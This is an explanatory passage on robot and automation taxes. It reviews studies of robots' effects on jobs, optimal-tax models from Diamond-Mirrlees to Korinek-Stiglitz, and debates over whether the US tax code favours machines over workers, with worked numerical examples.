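Two studies shaped this debate, and they seem to disagree. *Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018), the published version of the research that Powers cited against Gates, compared 14 industries in 17 rich countries from 1993 to 2007 to test whether those that added more robots per hour of work then developed differently. A growing industry may buy robots because it is growing, which would make robots look good for jobs. Graetz and Michaels therefore predicted each industry's use of robots from the share of its work in 1980 that robots later became able to do, such as welding and lifting.

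"Robots at Work" found that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour, or about 5% over 14 years. It found no significant effect on total hours worked, although the share worked by low-skilled workers fell.

In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 US commuting zones, areas within which people both live and work, from 1990 to 2007. A zone with many car workers was more exposed to robots than one with many hospital workers, because car makers bought far more robots. They based each industry's exposure partly on how many robots the same industry had installed in Europe, so that a local slump in a place like Michigan couldn't distort the result.

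One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with jobs in a zone by about 0.39 percentage points and wages by about 0.77%, compared with less exposed zones. The national effect was smaller because cheaper cars from one zone benefit buyers and businesses elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo used an economic model to account for this and estimated that the share of people with jobs fell by 0.2 percentage points nationally and wages by 0.42%. That is up to 400,000 jobs lost over the period, or less than 0.3% of American employment in 2007.

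The results differ partly because the studies measured different things. If a car plant replaces 100 welders and nearby restaurants lose customers, a comparison of commuting zones includes the waiters who lose their jobs, but a comparison of industries doesn't link those waiters to the plant's robots. An industry can also keep its total hours steady by selling more at lower prices, while a town whose plant closes still loses jobs. Most of the countries in Graetz and Michaels's study were European, and employers there may have been slower to lay people off. A loss as small as the one Acemoglu and Restrepo found for the whole country could also easily go undetected in industry data, so "no significant effect" doesn't mean no effect.

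*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen, Suedekum and colleagues, 2021) later explained more of the difference, using German data from 1994 to 2014. It found that each robot replaced about two manufacturing jobs, but new jobs in services made up for the loss. Many factory workers stayed with their employers and moved to different tasks. The manufacturing jobs disappeared largely because companies hired fewer young people.

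*Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) looked at individual French manufacturers between 2010 and 2015. Only about 1% of them adopted robots, but these were large companies that produced about a fifth of the sector's output. The adopters then hired more people, while their competitors lost business and cut more jobs than the adopters added, so employment fell overall.

In Japan, robots seem to have created jobs. Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2024), in *Robots and Employment*, estimated from data for 1978 to 2017 that a 1% fall in the price of robots raised employment by 0.44%. Japanese manufacturers exported a great deal, so lower costs could win them many new customers abroad.

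The French and German findings suggest that most of the taxes politicians had proposed were poorly targeted. Hamon's tax would have exempted companies with growing workforces, including the French companies whose robots led to job losses at their rivals. De Blasio's charge would also have missed those companies, and it would have collected little in Germany, where the people who lost out were mostly young workers whom companies had never hired. A tax on every robot would have reached both groups of employers, but it would also have hit robots that helped create jobs.

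These studies also suggest that the tax would have raised little. In 2017, the combined income and payroll taxes on a single worker earning $50,000 came to $13,289. If all 400,000 jobs in Acemoglu and Restrepo's highest estimate had paid that wage, and the government had charged that much tax each year for each job, it would have collected $5.3 billion a year, about 0.16% of federal revenue. This is a reason to doubt that the robot tax of 2017 could have rescued the budget, but not that it could have helped the towns where the losses were concentrated.

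### Why the idea stalled

Of the explanations for why the robot tax stalled, fear of losing investment has the most direct evidence. In the debate, Kallas gave it as her reason for opposing the tax, and her group voted heavily against the tax the next day. South Korea raised its tax credits again when investment fell. Politicians can act on this fear without proof, and neither case shows that a robot tax would have driven companies away.

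The robotics industry opposed the tax, but there is no evidence that its opposition changed any votes. The federation's statement to Reuters came after the vote, and the EPP and the liberals had their own reasons to dislike new taxes on business. Party loyalty explains the roll call at least as well as lobbying does.

Critics' favourite objection in 2017 was that there was no workable definition of a robot, which would have been a serious problem for anyone drafting a law. But it probably didn't decide the vote in Strasbourg. Members kept the request for a common definition in the resolution, and they also supported a register of advanced robots, which would need a definition as much as a tax would. In the United States, no robot tax got far enough for the definition to stop it. Yang, who was worried about automation, avoided the problem by proposing a value-added tax, though he may have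 had other reasons for choosing it.

Low unemployment is a reasonable explanation for the lack of interest in America, though the only evidence for it is timing. The unemployment rate was 4.6% when Gates gave his interview and 3.5% just before the pandemic. Lockdowns, not robots, pushed it to 14.8% in April 2020. By the spring of 2022 it was below 4% again, and it is hard to win support for slowing automation when many employers can't find enough staff. The explanation works less well in the EU, where unemployment was about 8% when the Parliament voted.

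Politicians used the mixed evidence on jobs. Moedas told the Parliament that forecasts ranged from catastrophe to job creation, and Delvaux agreed that the studies diverged. But Moedas wanted more consultation before any new law, while Delvaux thought governments should prepare for several outcomes, including a bad one. The final versions of the two main studies of robots and jobs appeared only after the vote, so they can't have decided it, though earlier versions were already circulating. Their later influence on politicians can only be inferred. At most they made it harder to argue that robots had already caused a national emergency, and in 2025 Sanders's staff based their case on what AI might do next.

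## Does economic theory support taxing robots?

Most economic models that support a robot tax support a small, often temporary one, and only because the government lacks better ways to help displaced workers. Summers argued in 2017 that a country should let robots raise output and use other taxes to share the gains. A theorem from 1971 supports that position for a government that can tax whatever it likes. Later models limit what the government can tax or whom it can help, and the case for taxing robots gets stronger as those limits tighten.

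### Why economists start from zero

Suppose two warehouses, North and South, can rent packing machines that cost $10,000 a year to provide. In each warehouse, the first machine adds $19,000 a year to output, the second $16,000, the third $13,000, the fourth $11,000 and the fifth $8,000, so each rents four. South's machines have arms and therefore count as robots, which the government then taxes at $5,000 a year each. South now pays $15,000 per machine and keeps only two, while North still rents four.

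| | Machines (North and South) | Output | Output minus machine costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 4 and 4 | $118,000 | $38,000 |
| Tax on South's machines | 4 and 2 | $94,000 | $34,000 |
| The same six machines, shared equally | 3 and 3 | $96,000 | $36,000 |
| Tax on both warehouses' machines | 2 and 2 | $70,000 | $30,000 |

With the tax on South's machines, moving one machine from North to South would add $2,000 to output without using any more resources. Economists call production efficient when no such improvement is possible. Taxing both warehouses would treat them alike, but they would then do without four machines that are each worth more than they cost.

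Diamond and Mirrlees (1971), in *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I*, proved that a government with enough other taxes should not accept this kind of waste, even if it badly wants to reduce inequality. Applied to the warehouses, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Suppose the government has chosen the best taxes it can, and they include the charge on South's machines.
2. Moving one machine to South would produce $2,000 more from the same machines and workers.
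3. The government can adjust its other taxes so that shoppers pay the same prices as before and workers take home the same pay. Nobody is worse off.
4. The government can then divide the $2,000 equally among everyone, which makes them all better off. The original taxes were therefore not the best it could choose.

The same argument works against a tax on any intermediate input, so under these conditions the right tax on robots is zero. If the government wants to help South's packers, it can cut the tax on their wages and let South use as many machines as it likes. In Diamond and Mirrlees's model, efficient production remains the right policy even though taxes on goods distort what people buy and the distribution of income is not the best imaginable.

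The proof depends most on step 3, which requires a separate tax rate for every good and every kind of work. For example, the government must be able to tax a packer's hour and an engineer's hour at different rates. Diamond and Mirrlees wrote that they would not expect their result to hold if it couldn't. They also assumed that firms earn no pure profit, or that the government collects it, because otherwise moving the machine could change the incomes of the warehouses' owners. Finally, they assumed that producers do no direct harm to bystanders, so the theorem doesn't cover Shiller's argument that robots can damage a whole town.

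### When the tax office can't tell workers apart

An ordinary income tax depends on how much people earn, regardless of their job. Suppose a machinist earns $20 an hour and an engineer earns $40. The machinist makes $800 in a 40-hour week, and the government would like to add $200. But the engineer can also make $800 by working 20 hours, and the tax office sees only the $800. If everyone who earns $800 gets the extra $200, some engineers will cut their hours to collect it. The more generous the payment, the more engineers will do this, which limits how much the government can give machinists.

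A robot tax can loosen that limit. If robots compete with machinists and make engineers more productive, taxing robots raises the machinist's wage and lowers the engineer's. If the wages become $21 and $38, for example, the machinist makes $840 a week, and an engineer has to work about 22 hours to match that. Pretending to be a machinist is now less attractive, so the government can be more generous to real machinists.

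Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, credit the economist Naito with first showing, in 1999, that the best policy in this situation can involve inefficient production. The argument holds only if one type of worker can't fully replace another. If an engineer were a machinist who worked twice as fast, the engineer's wage would always be double the machinist's, and a robot tax couldn't change that ratio.

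A low robot tax wastes very little. If the tax were $500 per machine, both warehouses would still rent all four of their machines. At $1,500, each would give up its fourth machine and lose the $1,000 that machine was worth above its cost. At $5,000, each would lose $4,000. In the simplest version of the model by Rebelo and colleagues, with hours of work held fixed, a 5.1% robot tax wastes about 0.3% of the output that depends on non-routine workers such as engineers, while a 51% tax wastes about 12.6%. This is why such models tend to produce a tax that is small but above zero.

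### A tax for today's workers only

In the full model in the December 2020 revision of "Should Robots Be Taxed?", people choose routine or non-routine work before their careers start and stay in it for four decades. Non-routine skills take more effort to learn for some people than for others. A "robot" is any input that replaces routine workers and makes non-routine workers more productive, so the term covers software as well as mechanical arms. Robots get steadily cheaper. Rebelo and colleagues fitted the model to American data for 1987 to 2017. In 1987, 56% of workers had routine jobs, and non-routine workers earned 19% more.

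If American taxes stay as they were, cheaper robots greatly increase inequality and leave routine workers worse off. The best policy in the model includes a robot tax of 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the decade from 2028, 0.6% in the decade from 2038, and zero after that.

The tax ends because of how people choose careers. A 45-year-old machinist chose that job long ago, so extra help for workers that age can't draw more of them into it. A 15-year-old is still choosing, and good pay for routine work would encourage them to take it up. The government therefore protects the older worker and leaves the younger one with a strong incentive to train for something else.

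Rebelo and colleagues recognise that a government would struggle to keep to this plan. In 2048 there may still be routine workers who can't switch, and taxing robots would help them too. If young people expect the government to extend the tax, its promise to end it won't affect their choice of career. The model also lets the government tax each generation differently, which real governments do only in limited ways.

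Rebelo and colleagues calculate that after the 2017 tax reform, existing American taxes already amounted to a robot tax of 1.8%. The best policy would add 3.3 percentage points in the first decade, bringing the total to 5.1%, and 0.4 points in the second. From 2038 the existing tax would be too high.

They also disagree with Gates about the reason for the tax. In their model, automation raises total tax revenue, so there is no lost revenue to replace. This result depends on the assumption that robot makers earn no profit, so the gains from automation go to non-routine workers, whose wages are subject to income tax. If most of the gains went to lightly taxed profits instead, as many people feared in 2026, revenue could fall.

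In an earlier model, published by Slavík and Yazici in 2014, the tax on equipment instead starts high, rises and stays there. Rebelo and colleagues explain that this model leaves out technical progress and career choice. If robots keep getting cheaper, routine workers eventually stop working. They then have no wages for a robot tax to protect, so the best rate is zero even if nobody can retrain. Those workers would need other support.

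*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) extends the 2014 model to AI that automates non-routine office work. In the extended model, taxing AI becomes worthwhile once office workers start to consider switching to manual jobs.

### Setting the rate from measured wages

In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2022), Costinot and Werning looked for a tax formula that doesn't require a detailed theory of how robots and people share tasks. In their model, workers have many different skills but all face the same income tax. The government can also tax firms that supply a new technology, such as robot makers. Costinot and Werning call this "predistribution" because it changes wages before the income tax applies.

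In their formula, the tax makes robot buyers pay for the income tax revenue the government loses when robots widen wage gaps. Suppose, using invented round numbers, that Americans earn $10 trillion a year and firms spend $50 billion on robots.

- Firms buy 1% more robots, which costs them $500 million.
- The extra robots widen the gaps between lower and higher wages by 0.001%.
- The government adjusts the income tax so that people at every level of income are as well off as before. To do this it has to tax extra earnings slightly more, so people work a little less and earn $33 million less in total.
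- With a 30% tax on each extra dollar earned, the government loses about $10 million.
- That is 2% of the $500 million, so the right robot tax is 2%.

This calculation holds everyone's well-being constant, so it doesn't require a view on how much inequality is acceptable. Officials need to know only how robots affect wages, how working hours respond, and what income tax rates are.

Costinot and Werning took the effect of robots on wages from Acemoglu and Restrepo's research on American commuting zones. Their published paper puts the tax at 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value, according to MIT's *Should we tax robots?* The April 2022 draft had 3.78% to 6.42%, so the result is sensitive to the details, though both ranges are low. The published range for Chinese imports is lower still, at 0.03% to 0.11%, because the United States spends far more on imports than on robots, while the two had effects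 of similar size on wages. In the example above, if a $500 billion technology widened wage gaps by the same amount, the tax would be 0.2%.

The same logic helps explain one of their odder results, that the best tax may fall as robots spread and inequality rises. The tax depends on the harm per dollar of additional robots, not the harm earlier robots have already done. If spending on robots in the example grew from $50 billion to $200 billion and a 1% increase in robots still had the same effect on wages, the tax would fall from 2% to 0.5%. If that effect grew faster than spending, the tax would rise. Costinot and Werning found that the tax falls in a simple model economy where the government gives priority to the poorest households and cheaper machines increase inequality. An earlier version of *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* also proves that technological progress remains welcome even when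 the government's tax tools are limited.

Shiller doubted that governments would ever redistribute enough through income taxes. Costinot and Werning considered a numerical example in which income taxes are far from ideal. The best policy on machines could then be a large tax or a large subsidy, but either would do much less good than changing the income tax. This weakens Shiller's case for a robot tax as a substitute, unless voters would accept a robot tax but reject the better income tax.

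Costinot and Werning's optimal tax of 1% to 3.7% is for industrial robots and shouldn't be applied to AI. "Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI" cites evidence that AI has reduced the wage gap between routine and non-routine workers, whereas earlier automation widened it. If a technology narrowed wage gaps throughout the economy, Costinot and Werning's formula would produce a subsidy instead of a tax.

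### When the best tax is a subsidy

Thuemmel (2023), in *Optimal Taxation of Robots*, found a case for subsidising robots without assuming any change in the technology. The model separates non-routine workers into office and manual jobs. Suppose a cleaner earns $15 an hour, a machine operator $25 and an engineer $45. Robots lower the operator's wage and raise the other two, which widens the gap between the operator and the engineer but narrows the gap between the cleaner and the operator. A tax on robots would therefore help the operator but hurt the cleaner.

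Which effect matters more depends on the numbers. In Thuemmel's model, fitted to data, a subsidy is best while robots are expensive, and a tax becomes best as they get cheaper. In "Should Robots Be Taxed?", however, the tax falls towards zero, so theory doesn't settle whether a robot tax should rise or fall over time.

Thuemmel's estimates of the tax are also low. In the 2018 draft, they were 1.8% if workers can't change occupation and 0.86% if they can. The difference makes sense because a machinist who can become a technician needs less protection.

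In the published paper, Thuemmel finds that most of the possible gain comes from improving the income tax, and that taxing robots differently from other equipment adds almost nothing. If he is right, even a modest cost of deciding which machines count as robots would outweigh the benefit of taxing them separately.

### Displaced workers who cannot borrow

In the models so far, the case for a robot tax comes from wanting to help lower-paid workers. Beraja and Zorzi (2022), in *Inefficient Automation*, reached a similar policy without assuming that goal. Their argument rests on two difficulties people face after losing a job to a machine: finding new work takes time, and banks won't lend them enough to live on in the meantime.

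Suppose a machinist who earned $50,000 a year spends two years retraining on $20,000 a year, then finds a job that pays $55,000. With a loan against those future earnings, the machinist could get through the two years fairly comfortably. Without one, the household has to cut its spending by more than half, so a dollar now is worth far more to the machinist than a dollar in three years.

The employer ignores this and compares the cost of a robot today with later savings at an ordinary interest rate, say 5%. Beraja and Zorzi explain that firms ignore how automation lowers displaced workers' incomes just when those workers can't borrow. Firms therefore automate too quickly, even by the standards of a government with no interest in reducing inequality. Slides from 2023 contrast this with the work of Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles and of Costinot and Werning, who treat automation itself as efficient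 and tax it only to redistribute.

In the 2022 version, the best speed of automation was considerably slower than the one firms would choose. Slowing automation to that speed raised welfare by 4%, whereas Thuemmel found almost no gain from taxing robots. The benefits remained important even when the government already had generous social insurance. These results support a heavy robot tax more than the models about redistribution do.

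The 4% figure depends on the government being unable to get enough money to displaced workers directly. Loans for retraining, or the wage insurance that Shiller suggested, would ease workers' shortage of cash without delaying the adoption of robots. The problem is also smaller where displaced workers stay with the same employer, as many did in German factories. Like the tax in "Should Robots Be Taxed?", this one is meant only for a transition, since people who haven't yet started work can train for other jobs from the start.

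### Steering what gets invented

A tax can also change which machines companies develop. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) give the examples of navigation systems, which let people with little local knowledge work as drivers, and self-driving cars, which may replace drivers. Inventors choose between such projects based on profit and have little reason to consider the effect on wages.

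Korinek and Stiglitz began with a government that can't transfer money between people at all and can only influence technology. Their formula taxes an innovation if it reduces the incomes of people who need money most, and subsidises it if it raises them. One of their examples shows what such a government gives up. Machines do a share A of all tasks and people do the rest, and with K units of capital and L units of labour, output is

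(K/A)^A × (L/(1 − A))^(1 − A).

In a country with 40 units of capital and 60 of labour, output peaks at 100 when machines do 40% of tasks. Workers receive 60 of this and the owners of capital 40. If the government holds automation at 30% of tasks, output falls 2.1% to 97.9, but workers' income rises 14% to 68.5. Owners' income falls to 29.4.

A government that could transfer money would do better to keep the full 100 and give workers 70 of it, which is Summers's argument again. Korinek and Stiglitz's case assumes that the transfers don't happen. The size of the tax it supports also depends on whose welfare counts. In the 2025 version, robots can do exactly what workers do. Suppose workers would earn $25 an hour without robots, and robots do the same work for $20. Employers then won't pay a person more than $20. A government that cares only about workers sets a $5 tax, which raises the cost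 of robots to $25, and nobody uses them. A government satisfied with the existing split between workers and owners sets no tax.

The 2026 version adds a limit to this strategy. As machines make labour less valuable, steering innovation at first becomes more useful, but past a certain point its benefit shrinks and the government should rely more on redistribution. A 10% raise adds $2 an hour to a $20 wage, but only 20 cents if machines have pushed the wage down to $2. Steering also does more good where safety nets are weak.

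Predicting which inventions will help workers is difficult. Ride-hailing apps let drivers spend less time looking for passengers, so each driver can complete more trips. Korinek and Stiglitz think the apps nevertheless reduced drivers' earnings, because demand for rides didn't grow as much as the supply. An official deciding whether to tax or subsidise such an app would have had to forecast how many more rides people would take.

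Korinek and Stiglitz accept that their tax formula would be hard to apply. They suggest that governments could consider workers when choosing which research to fund, and that works councils could influence which machines their companies buy. They also recommend lower taxes on labour, which would make every labour-saving invention less profitable without officials having to judge any of them. *Automation and Taxation* (2021) mentions the related result that reforming American taxes could raise labour's share of income. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson also include tax reform among nine policies to encourage AI that works alongside people. They blame the shortage of such AI partly on companies' incentives and partly on an ideology that favours automation for its own sake.

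### How far is this from Gates's tax?

Gates's proposal, on its fullest reading, would have charged $13,289 a year for a robot that replaced one worker earning $50,000. If the robot costs $30,000 a year to own and run, that is a 44% tax.

| Source of the rate | Tax rate | Tax per year on a $30,000 robot |
|---|---|---|
| Gates, fullest reading | 44% | $13,289 |
| Rebelo and colleagues, decade from 2018 | 5.1% | $1,530 |
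| Rebelo and colleagues, decade from 2028 | 2.2% | $660 |
| Rebelo and colleagues, decade from 2038 | 0.6% | $180 |
| Costinot and Werning, published range | 1% to 3.7% | $300 to $1,110 |
| Thuemmel, 2018 draft, fixed occupations | 1.8% | $540 |
| Thuemmel, 2018 draft, workers can switch | 0.86% | $258 |

*Each rate applies to the robot's whole annual cost. A tax on the purchase price alone would raise less.*

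The highest of these modeled rates would produce a tax about a ninth the size of Gates's. A tax that small would rarely change an employer's decision to automate, since replacing the worker with this robot saves $23,825 a year. Research by Beraja and Zorzi and by Korinek and Stiglitz can justify slowing automation much more, but only if governments can't or won't support displaced workers in other ways.

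These models all tax the machine's value or the choice of technology, rather than taxing the robot as if it were the worker. That avoids Varoufakis's first objection to Gates, that someone would have to work out what the missing worker would have earned. But most of the models require the government to recognise a robot. Rebelo and colleagues assume that the government can see every robot purchase and tax robots separately from other equipment. If officials mistakenly taxed a tool that makes routine workers more productive, they would lower the wages they meant to raise. Beraja and Zorzi's tax likewise has to fall on machines that displace people. Costinot and Werning need a category of products that officials can both tax and link to changes in wages. Industrial robots roughly fit, because the industry counts them, but it would be much harder to define such a category for office software.

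Diamond and Mirrlees's result rules out taxes on all intermediate inputs, so it doesn't depend on identifying robots. The same is true of Thuemmel's main recommendation to improve the income tax, Korinek and Stiglitz's proposal to tax labour less, and a tax on compute. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) assesses a compute tax alongside robot and token taxes.

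## Does the US tax code favour machines over workers?

The US tax code favours machines over workers, mainly because it taxes pay and much less because it lets companies write off equipment quickly. Supporters of robot taxes and compute taxes both base their arguments on this bias, as Gates did in 2017 when he compared a factory worker's taxes with a robot's. The bias also matters for Diamond and Mirrlees's argument against taxing equipment, which depends on the government having chosen its other taxes well. If the government taxes wages too heavily, a tax on some machines might correct a distortion instead of creating one.

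### One job under the law of 2026

Suppose a profitable company needs a job done for five years. It can hire a worker for $50,000 a year, subscribe to an AI service for $50,000 a year, or pay $250,000 for a machine that lasts five years. The worker is single and has no other income.

| Per year | Worker | AI subscription | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Employer's payroll tax | $3,825 | $0 | $0 |
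| Corporate tax saved by deducting the cost | $11,303 | $10,500 | $10,500 |
| Net cost to the company | $42,522 | $39,500 | $39,500 |
| Employee's payroll tax | $3,825 | $0 | $0 |
| Employee's federal income tax | $3,820 | $0 | $0 |

*The machine's column spreads its price and tax saving evenly over five years. The table leaves out state taxes and fringe benefits.*

The company can deduct the full cost of all three, including the employer's payroll tax, so the deduction gives machines no advantage. The worker still costs $3,022 a year more than the alternatives because the company pays $3,825 in payroll tax, which comes to $3,022 after the deduction. Taxes take another $7,645 out of the worker's pay, leaving $42,355. In total, the government collects $11,470 on the job, or 21% of the $53,825 the company spends.

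The employee's share of the tax can also affect the company's choice. Suppose the worker won't take the job for less than $42,355 a year after tax. Without taxes on pay, a machine would have to cost less than $42,355 a year to be cheaper than the worker. With those taxes, employing the worker costs $53,825, so the machine only has to cost less than that. But if the worker would accept lower pay, the taxes reduce the wage and the company has less reason to automate.

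Expensing changes only when a company deducts the cost of the machine, and gives a company that pays cash no advantage over hiring. The buyer of this machine saves $52,500 in tax at once. If the company had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, starting at once, the saving would be worth about $47,700 today at a 5% discount rate. Expensing is therefore worth about $4,800, or $950 for each year of use. At a 10% discount rate, it is worth about $8,700.

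The tax break is larger when the company borrows. Suppose a machine costs $100,000, lasts one year and brings in $105,000 at the end of it, just enough to repay a 5% loan. Expensing saves the company $21,000 immediately, so it borrows only $79,000. A year later it owes $22,050 in tax and $82,950 to the lender, which uses up the whole $105,000. But it can also deduct the $3,950 of interest, which saves another $830, so the government has subsidised a machine that would otherwise only have broken even.

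The government recovers some of that subsidy if the lender pays tax on the interest. Companies can also deduct interest on money borrowed to pay wages, but they borrow more readily for equipment, which they have to pay for in advance and can offer as security. According to Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy*, this subsidy encourages companies to finance AI data centres with debt and raises financial risks.

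Despite the zeros in the table, some of the money spent on machines is taxed, because part of the $50,000 becomes wages for engineers and electricians, who owe income and payroll tax. Hemel (2019), in *Does the Tax Code Favor Robots?*, asked whether robots are capital or the embedded labour of the people who made them, and considered the code's supposed bias towards robots an illusion. The amount of tax the government recovers depends on the product. A subscription that pays mostly for imported chips would bring in little, and Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI owe no federal corporate income tax because they make no profit.

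### How economists arrived at 25% and 5%

*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) provides the best-known evidence for a bias towards machines. It reduces the tax system to two effective rates, one on labour and one on equipment and software.

The labour rate is the gap between what a company spends on a worker and what the worker gets. It includes the 15.3% payroll tax and an average income tax of about 10% for people outside the top 5% of earners. Acemoglu and colleagues also valued a dollar of employer-paid benefits at only 65 cents to the worker, which added about three percentage points. The result was 25.5%, or 33.5% with the public benefits people lose when they find work.

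The equipment rate measures the gap between what a machine earns for the company and what the investors keep. If the machine earns 5% a year after wear and tear and the investors keep 4.5%, the rate is 10%. Under full expensing, a machine that just breaks even bears no corporate tax, as in the example of the $100,000 machine before the interest deduction. Any remaining tax depends on who paid for the machine:

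- If a corporation sold shares to pay for it, the rate is the shareholders' own tax on dividends and gains. This averages roughly 12% to 15%, because pension funds and many other shareholders pay nothing.
- If the owners of a partnership or similar business used their own money, the rate is zero, because such businesses don't pay corporate tax.
- If a corporation issued bonds, the rate is slightly below zero, because the interest deduction is worth a little more than the tax that bondholders pay.

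The average effective tax rate on equipment and software was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform. Faster write-offs explain about half of the fall between 2000 and the 2010s.

The 5% figure relies on full expensing, which Congress had scheduled to shrink from 2023. By 2026, a company could have deducted only 20% of a machine's price at once. The 2025 tax law restored the full deduction for equipment put into use after 19 January 2025, according to BDO's *4 Key OBBBA Provisions Data Centers Need to Know*. For the $250,000 machine, the change from 20% to 100% is worth about $3,800. The law therefore brought back roughly the 5% rate instead of pushing it lower. It also allows immediate deductions for research and for factories, but companies must still write off most other buildings over three to four decades. A data centre's owner can therefore deduct the full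 price of the chips at once, but generally not that of the building.

### What would better rates look like?

Acemoglu and colleagues then calculated that the rates that would raise the same revenue with the least harm were 18.22% for labour and 26.65% for capital, almost the reverse of the existing pattern. Taxes usually do less harm when they fall on things that shrink little in response. In this model, a 1% rise in after-tax pay increases work by 0.7%, and a 1% rise in after-tax returns increases capital by 0.65%. The two respond about equally, which alone would justify similar rates. Labour gets the lower rate because the job market in the model already leaves too few people employed. The model represents this problem as a 15% gap between wages and what workers could earn otherwise, based on the typical lasting loss of earnings after losing a job.

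Moving from the tax rates of the 2010s to these rates would raise employment by 4.02%. Overall welfare would rise by much less, the equivalent of 0.38% of consumption, partly because people who work more give up free time.

If Congress won't change the taxes on labour and capital, the model supports a tax on automation to discourage companies from buying machines that barely save them money. A $50,000 machine that replaces a worker costing $53,825 saves the company $3,825 before corporate tax, but the government loses $11,470 in taxes on pay unless the worker finds another job. With an automation tax of 10.15%, the machine would cost $55,075 and the company would keep the worker. The company would still buy a machine that did the job for $30,000. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that this tax would raise employment by 1.14%, or about 1.8 million jobs in an economy with 160 million workers,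 and reduce output by 0.10%.

Unlike the robot tax that Gates proposed, this automation tax would fall only on machines doing jobs that people still do nearly as well. Acemoglu and colleagues note that the best policy often subsidises machines where they are clearly better. A compute tax would be even less targeted, because it would raise the cost of every use of a chip. In a comment published with the paper, the Harvard economist Lawrence Katz doubted that tax officials could identify which tasks a machine takes over. Another commentator, Eric Zwick, predicted that companies would find ways around the automation tax. They already pay consultants to reclassify parts of buildings as short-lived equipment so that they can expense them. Acemoglu agreed that putting the tax into practice needed more thought, and suggested cutting payroll taxes and the subsidies to capital if an automation tax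 proved unworkable.

The optimal rates also depend heavily on how strongly capital responds to tax. The model sets this response at 0.65, but Zwick cited estimates between 6 and 14, and Katz thought that capital's ability to move abroad could push the figure above one. Robert Hall, another economist in the discussion, estimated that if the response were unlimited, the optimal tax on capital would be around 10% instead of 27%. Acemoglu replied that the high estimates describe companies, while the best studies of savers find about 0.7. Even 10% is higher than the current 5%, so the conclusion that capital is taxed too lightly is more secure than the estimate of how much the rate should rise.

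### The case that capital is not undertaxed

In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, Michel (2026) disputes both that labour is losing income to capital and that the US tax code undertaxes capital. Michel works at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

Acemoglu and colleagues report that labour's share of output in private businesses outside farming fell from 63% in 1980 to 56% in 2017. Michel instead uses labour's share of net income, which leaves out depreciation, the part of output that only replaces worn-out equipment. That share has moved above and below an average of 69% and is now close to it again.

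Suppose a company produces $100 of output, pays $60 in wages and spends $10 replacing equipment. Workers receive 60% of output and 67% of net income. The company then switches to software that needs replacing sooner, so replacement costs rise to $15 and wages fall to $57. Workers now receive 57% of output but still 67% of net income. Michel's measure, the share of net income, is better for judging whether owners are gaining at workers' expense, because money spent replacing equipment isn't income for owners. But neither measure can show whether the tax code favours machines, since labour's share could stay level for decades under a biased code and foreign trade could lower it under a neutral one.

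Michel points out that companies also deduct wages immediately, so expensing machines is "equal treatment" and not a subsidy. This fits the worked example, at least for a company that doesn't borrow. Michel considers the employer's payroll tax the only significant tax asymmetry left in a company's choice between machines and workers, and follows most economists in assuming that workers bear it through lower wages. Workers on the minimum wage can't bear it this way, because their pay can't legally fall. Michel also accepts that the payroll tax changes how much people work, which is part of the harm Acemoglu and colleagues measure.

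The two sides' tax rates look irreconcilable:

| Source | Labour | Capital | What the capital rate measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues | 25.5% | About 5% | Tax on equipment that just breaks even, after write-offs and interest deductions |
| Michel, using Treasury and statutory rates | 17% on average, 40.8% at the top | About 40% at the top | Corporate tax on a dollar of profit, plus the top rate on what shareholders then receive |
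| Kyle Pomerleau, cited by Michel | Not given | Mid-20s to mid-30s | Average tax on investment across types of business and finance |

Most of the difference comes from how profitable the investment is. The $100,000 machine that brought in $105,000 bore no corporate tax, before counting the interest deduction. If it brings in $150,000 instead, the company owes $31,500 at the end of the year. The $21,000 it saved at the start has grown to $22,050 with interest, so the real tax is $9,450, or 21% of the additional $45,000. With expensing, the corporate tax therefore falls only on the rent, which is the return above normal.

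Existing taxes already reach the kind of exceptional profits an AI boom might produce, as Michel argues, provided that companies report them in the United States. But a company considering one more ordinary machine faces very little tax on it, as Acemoglu and colleagues argue. Their measure is more useful for the choice between a worker and a machine, because a company will buy a very profitable machine at either tax rate.

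Michel also blames the 5% figure largely on a failure to account for timing. Zwick was similarly concerned that Acemoglu and colleagues estimated corporate tax rates from each year's receipts, even though expensing lowers receipts now and raises them later. This may have distorted their 10% figure for the 2010s. It matters less for the 5% figure because, under full expensing, the corporate rate doesn't affect the result for equipment that companies buy with shareholders' money.

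The timing problem is much worse for individual companies' tax rates. Ramzanali cites rates of 1.4% for Amazon and 2.4% for Microsoft, and $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025 for five large technology companies. A company that buys more equipment every year can keep postponing tax, so a low bill in one year doesn't show how much it will eventually pay.

These numbers reflect a disagreement about what governments should tax. Michel thinks they shouldn't tax the normal return on investment, because savers have already paid tax on the wages they invested. On that view, the tax rate on equipment that only breaks even should be near zero. But wages would still bear a tax that such equipment doesn't, which is a reason to look at the tax on wages before adding one on machines.

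### Treating workers and machines equally

According to PYMNTS, Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, told the *Wall Street Journal* that companies that replace workers with machines pay less total tax than those that employ people. He said correcting this imbalance could work better than a new tax on computing. Congress could correct it by cutting payroll taxes or slowing write-offs, neither of which requires officials to define a robot or count tokens.

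Cutting payroll taxes addresses the larger part of the gap. Without the employer's half of these taxes, the worker in the example would cost the company $39,500 after tax, the same as the machine. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that the cuts in capital taxes between 2000 and the mid-2010s cost about $163,000 for each job they created. Cutting labour taxes by the same amount would have cost about $46,000 per job, partly because it would have discouraged automation, while the actual cuts encouraged it.

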